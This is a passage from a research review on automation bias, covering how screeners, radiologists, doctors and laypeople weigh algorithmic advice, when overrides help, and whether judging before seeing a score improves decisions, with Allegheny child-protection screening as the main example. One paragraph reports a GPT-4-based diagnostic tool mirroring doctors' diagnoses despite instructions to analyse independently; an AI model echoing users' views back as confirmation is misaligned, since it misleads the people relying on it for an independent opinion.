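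There is some evidence that people defer less to bad advice. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, had people estimate the number of people in photographs, with advice labelled as an algorithm's or as the average guess of 5,000 people. Participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to the crowd's, especially on hard pictures. When the advice was twice the true number, they cut its weight by about 0.14 if it was labelled as the algorithm's and 0.11 if it was labelled as the crowd's. But a wrong risk score is rarely as easy to spot as a doubled count of people in a photograph.

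Collins is right that movement towards a score does not show bias. Changing when people see the score is a better test. A person who updates perfectly on a fixed set of facts reaches the same answer whichever fact comes first, so if the timing of the score alone changes people's answers, they are not updating perfectly. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) found that timing did change people's answers, although those who saw typical advice first ended up close to it less often.

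In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), an ideal decision-maker is never worse off for having an AI tool, since she can always ignore it. But to update ideally, she has to know how reliable she and the tool each are and how much of their evidence overlaps. The paper models a person who gets only the overlap wrong and treats the tool's output as independent of what she already knows, an error called correlation neglect.

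Because of this error, advice that looks useful can make a worker's estimates less accurate. Suppose an experienced worker has a typical error of 3 and a weak tool has one of 5, and the tool uses only records that she has already read. In Amin and colleagues' model, the correlation between their errors is 0.6 and the best weight for the tool is zero. If she treats the tool as an independent source, she gives it a weight of 0.26, and the variance of her error rises from 9 to about 10.1.

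Screeners who judge first can still fall into correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent. By the time Allegheny's screeners rate a referral, they have read much of the material that the tool uses. If a mother's jail stay raises both the screener's rating and the tool's score, the screener may take the agreement as confirmation when the same fact has been counted twice. Her rating would be more independent if she rated the caller's account before opening the records, but she would then have less information.

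Relying on the algorithm can also be rational for the worker without being useful to the agency. Collins cites work showing that anchoring can be a sensible way to save mental effort. A screener with a long queue may reasonably lean on a good score and investigate less herself. Her judgement will then be close to the algorithm's, and the agency will get little of the second opinion it is paying for.

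### When an override helps

A screening decision has two options, so when a person overrides the tool, exactly one of them is right. Suppose staff override it in $n$ cases and are right in a share $p$ of them. They correct $np$ mistakes and introduce $n(1-p)$ new ones, so the net change in correct decisions is

$$np - n(1-p) = n(2p-1)$$

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, discretion helps only when $p$, the share of overrides that are right, is above one half. If staff override 250 flagged cases and are right in 40 per cent, they correct 100 mistakes and make 150, so 50 more decisions are wrong than if they had followed the tool.

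Whether overrides help depends on accuracy in the overridden cases, and overall accuracy can be a poor guide to that. A supervisor who would be right on only 700 of 1,000 referrals if she worked alone can still improve on a tool that is right on 800. If she overrides it on just 50 and is right on 35 of them, the total rises to 820. By contrast, the averages in Berger and colleagues' data imply that people kept their own answer against the AI system in about 24 of every 100 cases and were right in only about 10 of those, or roughly 43 per cent, so they would have done better on average by following the system.

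Mistakes at a hotline do not cost the same. Let $M$ be the cost of closing a referral when the child is in danger and $N$ the cost of a needless investigation. Overriding a high-risk default means closing the case, which saves $N$ if it is right and costs $M$ if it is wrong. Overriding a low-risk default means investigating, so the costs swap places. The thresholds are

$$p > \frac{M}{M+N} \text{ to close a high-risk case} \qquad p > \frac{N}{M+N} \text{ to investigate a low-risk case}$$

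If missing a child in danger is nine times as bad as a needless investigation, closing high-risk cases does more good than harm only if staff are right about more than 90 per cent of them. When staff choose to investigate low-risk cases, they need to be right about only slightly more than 10 per cent. Suppose the 250 overrides, at 40 per cent accuracy, were all closures of high-risk cases. They would avoid 100 needless investigations but miss 150 children in danger, a net loss equal to 1,250 needless investigations. If they were all investigations of low-risk cases, they would find 100 children in danger and add 150 needless investigations, a net gain equal to avoiding 750 needless investigations.

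This supports Allegheny's decision to make closing a high-risk referral harder than investigating a low-risk one. It does not settle how much harder, because that depends on how much worse it is to miss a child in danger than to investigate a family unnecessarily, and people disagree about that. An agency that considered missing a child infinitely worse would investigate every referral and would not need a score.

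### What approval and written reasons filter out

Requiring a supervisor's approval or a written reason makes each override more work. Staff will drop the ones they care least about or feel least sure of, and supervisors will refuse some of the rest. If wrongly overriding the algorithm is as harmful as wrongly following it, the requirement helps when fewer than half of the overrides it prevents would have been right.

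Suppose that the requirement stops 60 per cent of bad overrides and 30 per cent of good ones. Of the 250 overrides at 40 per cent accuracy, it would block 90 bad and 30 good, leaving 70 good and 60 bad. The overrides would then produce a net gain of 10 correct decisions instead of a net loss of 50. But if the staff had been right in 80 per cent of their overrides, the requirement would block 60 good and 30 bad, and the net gain would fall from 150 to 120. A requirement that stops a larger share of bad overrides than good ones can therefore still do harm if the staff's overrides are accurate enough. For closures of high-risk referrals at a cost ratio of nine, it would do harm only if more than 90 per cent of the blocked overrides were right.

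Requiring a written reason for an override also favours evidence that is easy to write down. A screener can record that an aunt now lives with the family, but may find it harder to record a sense that the caller was holding something back, even if that sense is the better evidence. A supervisor tired from a heavy workload may also let the default stand to avoid the paperwork.

Other restrictions on discretion have different effects. Collins reanalysed data from an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which some participants could adjust a model's forecasts. Among those who chose to use the model, people who could change each forecast by at most 10 points did about as well as the model alone. People who could change ten forecasts by any amount made them worse. A county can't limit the size of an override because a hotline decision is yes or no. It could, however, allow overrides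 at a score of 18 and forbid them at 20.

The same experiment suggests a reason to allow overrides even when they are slightly worse than the tool's recommendations. Participants were more likely to use the model if they could adjust it, and their forecasts improved mainly for that reason. Allegheny's staff can ignore the score in cases the protocols don't cover, so it may be worth accepting a few poor overrides if staff then take the score seriously.

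## Experiments that change when people see the algorithm's advice

Several experiments have shown one group of people an algorithm's advice from the start and had another group answer before seeing it. The results are easy to misread because the second group answers twice, once without the advice and once with it, and an agency acts on the final answer. A human-first design improves decisions only if these final answers are better than those of people who had the advice from the start.

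### Mock verdicts with wrong advice

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 Spanish adults judge three defendants online. For each case, participants read seven witness statements that either all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence. An invented AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right on the first two cases and wrong on the third, and nobody told participants how accurate it was.

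One group saw the AI system's rating first and either confirmed or changed it, then gave their own judgement with the rating hidden. The other group did the same two steps in reverse order. Both groups could answer high, medium or low.

On the third case, where the algorithm's rating was wrong, 66 per cent of the people who judged first were right before they saw the rating, but only 43 per cent gave the right final verdict after seeing it. Of the people who saw the rating first, 34 per cent were right when they confirmed or changed it, and 37 per cent were right in their closing judgement. With about 75 people in each group, the differences between these two figures and 43 per cent could easily be chance. The gap between 66 and 37 per cent shows how much wrong advice can reduce accuracy, but not that judging first leads to better verdicts, because the 66 per cent figure was measured before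 people saw the advice.

Few people in either group adopted the wrong rating outright (10 of the 74 who judged first and 15 of the 76 who saw the rating first). The counts imply that 32 of those who judged first finished on "medium". Many of them probably noticed the conflict and compromised, which a hotline screener can't do because there is no middle option.

Agudo and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100. The AI system was wrong on three cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had seen a wrong rating put the probability of guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 for people who had not seen it. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 71 with the wrong rating and 80 without it. The wrong advice moved the averages by about ten points, but not across the midpoint. Among people shown the wrong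 ratings, 31 per cent of those who had judged first got all three cases right, compared with 30 per cent of those who had not.

People who judged before seeing the algorithm's advice therefore made better first judgements, but their final verdicts were not clearly better. Agudo and colleagues suggest that another person should settle disagreements between the human and the AI system, in a role similar to that of the tie-breakers Berger and colleagues simulated.

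The evidence in these cases was one-sided by design, so they are a poor match for most hotline referrals. A closer match is forecasts about defendants, which Green and Chen tested in 2019. As Agudo and colleagues describe the experiment, participants estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who made an estimate and then revised it after seeing the algorithm's assessment were more accurate than those who saw the assessment first or never saw it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues call the gain marginal and add that an earlier, similar experiment, also led by Fogliato, found no difference in accuracy between the two orders.

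### Cognitive forcing

Asking for an answer before showing advice is a form of cognitive forcing, a step that interrupts quick, automatic decisions and makes people think. Hospitals use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for the same purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three kinds of forcing with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals and explained its suggestions.

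Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among these last three conditions and pooled them for their main analysis, so the pooled results don't separate the effect of answering first from the effects of waiting or clicking. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the right ingredient to remove.

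| | No AI system | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Meals where the suggestion was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the suggestion was wrong, although people with no AI system still did much better. Across all meals, it made almost no difference to accuracy. Judging from the averages, accuracy on the meals where the suggestion was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent, which cancelled most of the gain. Forcing made people more willing to reject the tool's suggestions, including some good ones.

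Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted and liked these designs slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. People who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. An agency that chooses the workflow its staff prefer could therefore end up with the one that misleads them most.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the benefit varied with need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. When the suggestion was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, with both the right ingredient and the best replacement, from 2 to 11 per cent among people who scored high and from 3 to 6 per cent among those who scored low. The smaller rise could be chance. Both groups gained about equally on the easier task of finding the ingredient to remove, and neither did better over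 all meals. If the same holds for hotline staff, a rating step may most help the screeners who would have thought hard about the referral anyway.

### Radiologists who kept their first reading

Professionals may hold on to a careful reading they have just finished more firmly than online workers, who have little reason to defend an answer about a plate of food. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw an AI system's output alongside the image, while the other eight had to record a provisional reading before they could see the output.

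Those eight revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which is about 5 per cent of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI system. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people switched in nearly 30 per cent of disagreements. Fogliato and colleagues point out that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, and that people find it hard to reverse a decision.

The radiologists who saw the AI system's output immediately agreed with it on 91 per cent of findings, compared with 89 per cent for those who read first. The gap was wider when the system flagged a finding as present. Those who saw the output immediately marked 71 per cent of flagged findings, compared with 65 per cent for those who read first.

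Flagging a finding had an effect beyond that of the confidence level shown with it. The system gave a confidence level for each finding and added a red triangle at 60 per cent or above. At that threshold, the share of findings marked jumped by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the output immediately, and by 11 points among those who made their own reading first. The second group changed very little after seeing the triangles, so most of their jump must have another cause, such as real differences between findings above and below the threshold. The triangle's effect on the first group was therefore probably closer to 13 points. Allegheny has a similar threshold between 17, which screeners see as a number, and 18, which they see as a high-risk notice.

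Seeing the AI output immediately made little difference to accuracy, which was 91 per cent for radiologists who did so and 90 per cent for those who read the images first. The AI system alone scored 94 per cent. All these figures look high because only 7 per cent of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored 93 per cent. The error rates are more informative, and they were also close. Radiologists who saw the output immediately missed 16 per cent of the findings that were present, and those who read first missed 17 per cent.

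Fogliato and colleagues found a difference when they split the answers by whether the AI system was right. They did this for the findings that radiologists seldom disagree about, where the correct answer is most certain. When the system was right, radiologists who saw its output immediately were right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for those who made their own reading first. When it was wrong, the figures were 62 and 66 per cent. The pattern is the same as with the meals, but the differences are small and come from only 19 people.

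Some of the secondary results also bear on hotlines:

- On findings that needed immediate care, the two groups marked almost the same share of the AI system's flags, 67 and 65 per cent. On less urgent findings, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent. The radiologists may have relied less on the flags when more was at stake, though Fogliato and colleagues ran this comparison only after seeing the main results.
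- Radiologists who saw the output immediately agreed with each other more. Their score on a standard measure of agreement beyond chance was 0.55, compared with 0.49 for those who read first. If a screener and her supervisor both start from the score, the supervisor's view adds less to hers.
- Reading first took no longer on average, at 191 seconds per image compared with 189. But radiologists who read first found the AI system less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

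### A language model as first or second opinion

The radiologists saw only a number and a flag, without reasons. Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they don't know the reasons behind it. If so, they should revise their judgements more when the advice comes with an explanation, and doctors working with a language model did.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US doctors up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. The doctors worked with a customised version of GPT-4, now several generations old. Twenty-seven saw its analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first using ordinary reference sources, pasted their answers into the system and then revised them. The system compared the doctor's reasoning with its own and criticised both. Graders, who did not know which group each answer came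 from, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

The doctors who answered first scored 75 per cent before seeing the analysis and 82 per cent afterwards. Those who saw it first scored 85 per cent, and the model alone scored 87 per cent. The three-point difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the analysis first. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of ten points, so it can't rule out a smaller one that would still matter.

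Doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 per cent higher (interval 1.1 to 16 per cent) than those who answered first on the final diagnosis and next steps, which decide what happens to the patient. This was one of several secondary outcomes, so it is weaker evidence than a main result, but it counts against the human-first design. The doctors who answered first did make good use of the advice, as their revisions raised the score on the same two parts in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

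The trial also showed a drawback of having doctors answer first that the other experiments could not have shown. The doctors' answers influenced the model, even though the developers had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the trial's preprint, reports a check of this in 58 cases. The model's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48 per cent of cases when it was given the doctor's answers, compared with 3 per cent when it was not. Some doctors were therefore getting their own opinion back and may have taken it as confirmation.

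*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines the same problem with eight models and published hospital cases. Once a clinician shares a diagnosis or a plan, the model's later advice can get better or worse. The Allegheny risk score avoids this because its model never receives the screener's rating. An agency that used a language model to read the screener's notes could avoid the problem by getting the model's output before giving it her view.

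A broader comparison also gives weak support for showing the advice early. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of people and AI systems working together in health care. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI output alongside their own assessment than when one side handed the case to the other. In a handover, the clinician did not necessarily judge the case first, so the result may be poor evidence about human-first designs.

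### Pathologists who read the same images twice

A first judgement can also be recorded long before the advice arrives. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology professionals estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The experiment shows how early advice affects people whose independent views are already on record, but it can't show which order is better because everyone did the unaided round first.

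The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when participants had as much time as they wanted, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. Participants gave the AI system's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one. They relied on it more under time pressure, and those with more experience relied on it less.

Laboratories often need to know only whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample is above a cut-off, because a genetic test may fail if there are too few. Rosbach and colleagues used a cut-off of 25 per cent and found that participants switched to the AI system's side of it in 67 of the 560 aided estimates. The advice made the estimates more accurate on average, but 38 of these switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one and only 29 did the reverse. Screening decisions are also yes or no, so a county can't assume that a tool that improves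 its staff's risk estimates will also improve their decisions.

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent, which is the 38 harmful switches divided by all 560 estimates. This understates the danger of wrong advice, since most of those estimates gave no opportunity for a harmful switch. But the advice may not have caused all 38 switches, because no group repeated the task without the AI system and some people would have crossed the cut-off on a second reading anyway.

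### Early advice from a tool that is always right

The clearest result against judging first comes from finance. Joaquin's master's thesis, *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice* (2023), studied conservatism bias, the tendency to change one's mind too little in response to new information. This bias leads people to overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones. In the experiment, 183 online workers played venture capitalists. They practised on 18 start-ups, learning each company's true chance of success, and then estimated the chances of nine more from ratings of factors such as leadership and competition.

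People without advice were off by 20.7 percentage points on average. Those who estimated first and revised after seeing the advice were off by 18.6 points, which was not significantly better. Those who saw the advice from the start were off by 12.7 points. Joaquin concludes that people who estimated first stayed too close to their own number. The experiment may have encouraged this by reminding them of their first estimate when the advice appeared.

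Joaquin told participants that the AI system was 80 per cent accurate, but its advice was always correct, so any movement towards it improved their answers. The experiment is good evidence that people defer more to advice they see early, but it can't show whether they would also have followed incorrect advice.

Joaquin's review of earlier experiments with human advisers suggests that the quality of the advice explains much of the disagreement between studies. Sniezek and Buckley found that people who answered before seeing the advice were the most accurate, but their advisers knew no more than they did. Rader and colleagues found that when the advice was typical of what people would have said anyway, people were about equally accurate whether they saw it before or after answering. When the advice was extreme, those who saw it first were less accurate.

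### How accurate the tool has to be

Judging first seems to help people when the tool is wrong and hurt them when it is right. Which effect is larger overall depends on how often the tool is right. Let $a$ be the share of cases where it is right, $g$ the accuracy that people gain by judging first when it is wrong, and $l$ the accuracy that they lose when it is right. The overall change in accuracy is

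$$(1-a)\,g - a\,l$$

which is positive only when

$$a < \frac{g}{g+l}$$

In the meal experiment, forcing gained 19 points when the suggestion was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right, so the two designs would tie with a tool that was right about 79 per cent of the time. The simulated AI system was right 75 per cent of the time, and forcing was one point ahead overall. For the X-ray findings that radiologists seldom disagree about, reading first gained 4 points when the system was wrong and lost 2 when it was right, so the designs would tie at about 67 per cent. The real system was far more accurate than that, which favours showing its output immediately. These thresholds are rough because small changes in the averages would change them a lot.

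They also treat every mistake as equally bad, which a hotline would not. Judging first could be worth doing even with a very accurate tool if it mainly stopped screeners from trusting scores that were too low, but it could do harm even with a mediocre tool if it mainly led them to dismiss high scores that were right.

### Results by task

The table leaves out the pathology experiment because everyone in it followed the same order.

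| Task and participants | Source | How often the tool was right | Final decisions of people who judged first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mock verdicts, 150 laypeople | Agudo and colleagues | 2 cases in 3 | No clear difference when the advice was wrong |
| Nine mock verdicts, 260 laypeople | Agudo and colleagues | 6 cases in 9 | No difference when the advice was wrong |
| Risk before trial, laypeople | Green and Chen | Sometimes wrong | Slightly more accurate |
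| Ingredients in meals, 199 online workers | Buçinca and colleagues | 75% | Better when the advice was wrong, no difference overall (three kinds of forcing pooled) |
| X-rays of dogs, 19 radiologists | Fogliato and colleagues | 94% | Better when the advice was wrong, worse when it was right, no clear difference overall |
| Written medical cases, 70 doctors | Everett and colleagues | Scored 87% alone | No clear difference overall, worse on final diagnosis and next steps |
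| Prospects of start-ups, 183 online workers | Joaquin | Always | Less accurate |

Only Green and Chen's experiment found that judging first reduced errors overall, and the reduction was small. In the meal and X-ray experiments, judging first mostly changed the kind of error people made. They copied fewer of the tool's mistakes but kept more of their own. When the tool was better than the people using it, as in the medical and finance experiments, judging first did not improve decisions overall and sometimes made them worse. None of these experiments involved child protection staff, and none followed people who had used a tool for months and had time to learn where it goes wrong.

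## Experiments on wrong advice and on how people weigh evidence

Judging a case before seeing a tool's advice protects people mainly from the tool's mistakes, so its value depends on how often they would otherwise follow those mistakes. Experiments that vary the advice but not when people see it measure more directly how often people follow wrong advice. Some also test whether a score changes how people reason as well as what they conclude. Except for a trial of a chatbot in working clinics, the experiments below used archived or invented cases, so nobody's treatment, sentence or job depended on the answers.

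### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast scans. Each mammogram had a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

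| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80 | 20 |
| Moderately experienced | 81 | 25 |
| Very experienced | 82 | 46 |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of the scans wrong.

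The radiologists had some reason to trust the suggestions. After ten right suggestions out of ten, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a success rate from a short record, gives a 92 per cent chance that the next one is right. In the test, only 70 per cent of the suggestions were right. Collins's objection to the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues therefore applies here too, although a radiologist can check a suggestion against the scan. The trade outlet Diagnostic Imaging also notes that nobody read the scans without AI for comparison. Some of the 12 scans may have been hard for everyone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the suggestions were simulated.

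A pilot with a commercial product avoids two of these problems. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten professional readers examine 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. The tool missed a cancer in 14 cases. The median reader caught 71 per cent of these cancers unaided and 39 per cent with the tool.

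The tool's false alarms did not make readers less accurate. On 14 scans where the tool wrongly marked something as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent with the tool and 21 per cent without it. Readers can check a marked spot and dismiss it, but they have no mark to check when the tool misses a cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked slightly less actively at the cancers the tool had missed, making 0.44 fixations per second with the tool and 0.47 without it. This difference was small compared with the drop in detection, so reduced looking may explain only part of that drop. The test set contained far more of the tool's mistakes than a normal day's work would, and all readers did the unaided round first.

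If hotline staff behave the same way, wrongly low scores are more dangerous than wrongly high ones. A screener who sees an 18 can search the file for what might explain it, but one who sees a 3 has nothing in particular to look for. In Allegheny, a low score may also come with a default to close the case.

False alarms can still mislead people who are new to the work. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On the scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave a clean result in 19 of 30 readings without it and in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 clean results to 14, and very experienced readers gave 19 both times. There were only three readers at each level, but the effect shrank with experience, as it did in the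 study by Dratsch and colleagues.

### Doctors with faulty language-model advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* was a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of the doctors chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

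Doctors given recommendations that contained errors scored 73 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 20). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases with faulty advice, the doctors lost about 28 points on each.

The comparison group had correct advice, so part of this gap reflects how much that advice helped. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show that faulty advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations did push accuracy below its baseline.

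*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy in a follow-up experiment. In it, 72 doctors with AI training received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating of the recommendation's accuracy, averaged across three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

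The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from the effect of the traffic light. The light is also a second piece of algorithmic advice, so doctors who followed it may have shifted some of their trust from one model to three others. That shift helps as long as the other models make different mistakes.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested a system that showed its risk assessment only when this was likely to improve on the person's own first prediction. Participants, who were not professionals, were more accurate with this system than people who always saw the assessment, and they responded more strongly to the advice they did receive. Such a system needs the person's first judgement as an input, so it is only possible in a human-first design.

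The same experiment found that people who saw the algorithm's assessment every time learned to imitate it, and even their first predictions began to resemble its past output. Von Felten and colleagues had suspected that repeated exposure could have this effect. It is a problem for human-first designs that always reveal the score.

Outside the laboratory, a model's output does not always have a detectable effect on what doctors write or decide. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared the clinical notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot called PreA with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and the doctors' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy PreA's output wholesale, but weaker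 evidence about how they would respond to wrong advice, because doctors who agree with mostly sound assessments will write similar notes whether or not they would have caught a bad one.

### Altered scores as anchors

A tool can also influence people a great deal without making them more or less accurate on average. Two experiments with COMPAS, a tool that many US courts use to predict reoffending, show this. The participants were online workers with no professional role in the courts, and they made predictions about real defendants from old records in Broward County, Florida. They received a dollar, plus a two-dollar bonus if more than 65 per cent of their predictions were right.

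In the first experiment, 225 workers each read 40 short profiles and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. Workers who saw only the profiles were right 54.2 per cent of the time, compared with 51.0 per cent for those who also saw the COMPAS score and 53.5 per cent for those who saw the score with a written warning about possible racial bias. These differences could all be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right 65 per cent of the time, so workers who always followed it would have been more accurate than all three groups.

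People gave varied accounts of how they used the score, although these averages could suggest that they ignored it. Some said they had ignored it, while others said they had relied on it heavily, started from it or used it to check their own view.

The second experiment changed the scores. One group saw each defendant's score lowered by three points, and another saw it raised by three, within the limits of the scale. The first group gave the same defendants an average risk rating of 3.88 and the second gave them 5.96. To express this as a share of the change in the score, researchers use the anchoring index:

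$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{average rating after high score} - \text{average rating after low score}}{\text{high score} - \text{low score}}$$

The index resembles the weight on advice, but it compares two groups and so does not require a first judgement. The two versions of a score were at most six points apart, so a difference of 2.08 in the ratings means people's ratings shifted by at least 35 per cent of the gap between the scores. The published index, an average across the 40 defendants, is 57 per cent.

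This shows that the scores moved people's ratings, but this could be anchoring or ordinary deference. The workers believed that the altered scores came from a real tool, and such a tool would usually have been more accurate than they were. To isolate anchoring, an experiment needs a number that nobody could mistake for advice. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, had legal professionals roll loaded dice before proposing a sentence for an invented shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number proposed about five months on average, and those who rolled a high number proposed about eight. If a dice roll can influence trained lawyers, a score of 18 may still influence a screener who has decided to disregard it.

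The two COMPAS experiments are compatible because accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, if the score pulls some predictions towards the right answer and others away from it. So an agency that finds no change in its overall screen-in rate after introducing a tool may still be treating many families differently.

### Officials and selective adherence

People may also follow advice more readily when it fits what they already believe about a group, a pattern known as selective adherence. Three experiments in the Netherlands tested for both this and automation bias. In each, participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

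The first two experiments used members of the public, and neither found that people followed the algorithm more than the expert. In the second, the experimenters also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from a human or an algorithm.

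The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who are closer to hotline staff. It again found no extra deference to the algorithm, but it did not reproduce the selective adherence. The researchers suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal, in which Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, and the effect in the second experiment may not hold for professionals. The civil servants also knew that the teacher they were deciding about was invented, which makes it easier to be careful.

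These experiments define automation bias as trusting an algorithm more than a person who gives the same advice, so people may have followed wrong advice even when an experiment found no automation bias. The source of the advice did matter in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Both groups changed their answers most often when they believed the advice came from an AI system, especially one described as highly confident. The results may conflict because people expect algorithms to be better at identifying objects than at judging teachers.

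Chugunova and Sele (2020), in *We and It*, reviewed 118 experiments and found that the kind of task affects how far people accept automated decisions. They also found that people readily rely on an algorithm's support, sometimes too much, but resist handing it the whole decision. Hotline tools support staff but leave the decision to them, so by this account over-reliance is more likely than it would be if the tools made the decision.

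Experience in a job can make people selective about which advice they trust. *'Just like I thought'* (2023) found that street-level officials, who apply rules to individual people, trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. If people accept advice only when they already agree with it, the advice can't correct their mistakes. Asking a screener to commit to a rating before she sees the algorithm's score might strengthen this habit, since she then knows whether the score confirms her view.

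### Perceived risk and the weight it carries

So far the question has been whether people adopt the tool's answer. A score can also change the decision by another route, which is to make people care more about risk relative to everything else. To see the difference, suppose that a screener's chance of sending a referral for investigation depends on how risky she thinks it is:

$$\text{chance of screening in} = c + k \times \text{perceived risk}$$

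Here $k$ is the weight she gives to risk, and $c$ is her general readiness to investigate. Say that $c$ is 10 percentage points and $k$ is 1.5. If she thinks the hungry seven-year-old has a 20 per cent chance of a later removal from home, she screens him in 40 per cent of the time. After she starts seeing scores, this rises to 55 per cent. There are three simple explanations:

- She now thinks his risk is 30 per cent.
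- She still thinks it is 20 per cent, but the weight she gives to risk has gone up to 2.25.
- She still thinks it is 20 per cent and gives risk the same weight, but has become 15 points readier to investigate anyone.

An agency that buys a tool to improve predictions hopes for only the first of these three explanations. An analyst who sees only the screener's decisions about this boy can't tell them apart. If the analyst also knows how the screener perceives the risk, she can easily separate the first explanation from the other two. To distinguish between the other two, she needs a referral at a different level of risk. For a family with a perceived risk of 10 per cent, the heavier weight would raise the screener's chance of screening in from 25 to 32.5 per cent, and the greater readiness would raise it to 40 per cent.

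Green and Chen (2021) used this logic in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. They collected risk estimates and decisions from 2,140 laypeople, with and without an algorithm's risk assessment, and examined how decisions changed with perceived risk. In simulated government tasks, participants decided either whether to release defendants before trial or whether to approve loans.

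The risk assessment changed participants' reasoning in both tasks. In the pretrial task, they became more sensitive to increases in perceived risk (a larger $k$), which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loan task, they became more cautious about risk in general and cut government aid by 8.3 per cent. Green and Chen conclude that these changes worked against the benefit of more accurate predictions.

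Giving risk more weight isn't always a mistake, since some people may have given it too little before. The problem is that nobody decided on the change. A county that adopts a score to help staff estimate risk hasn't decided that risk should count for more relative to other concerns, such as the harm an investigation does to a family.

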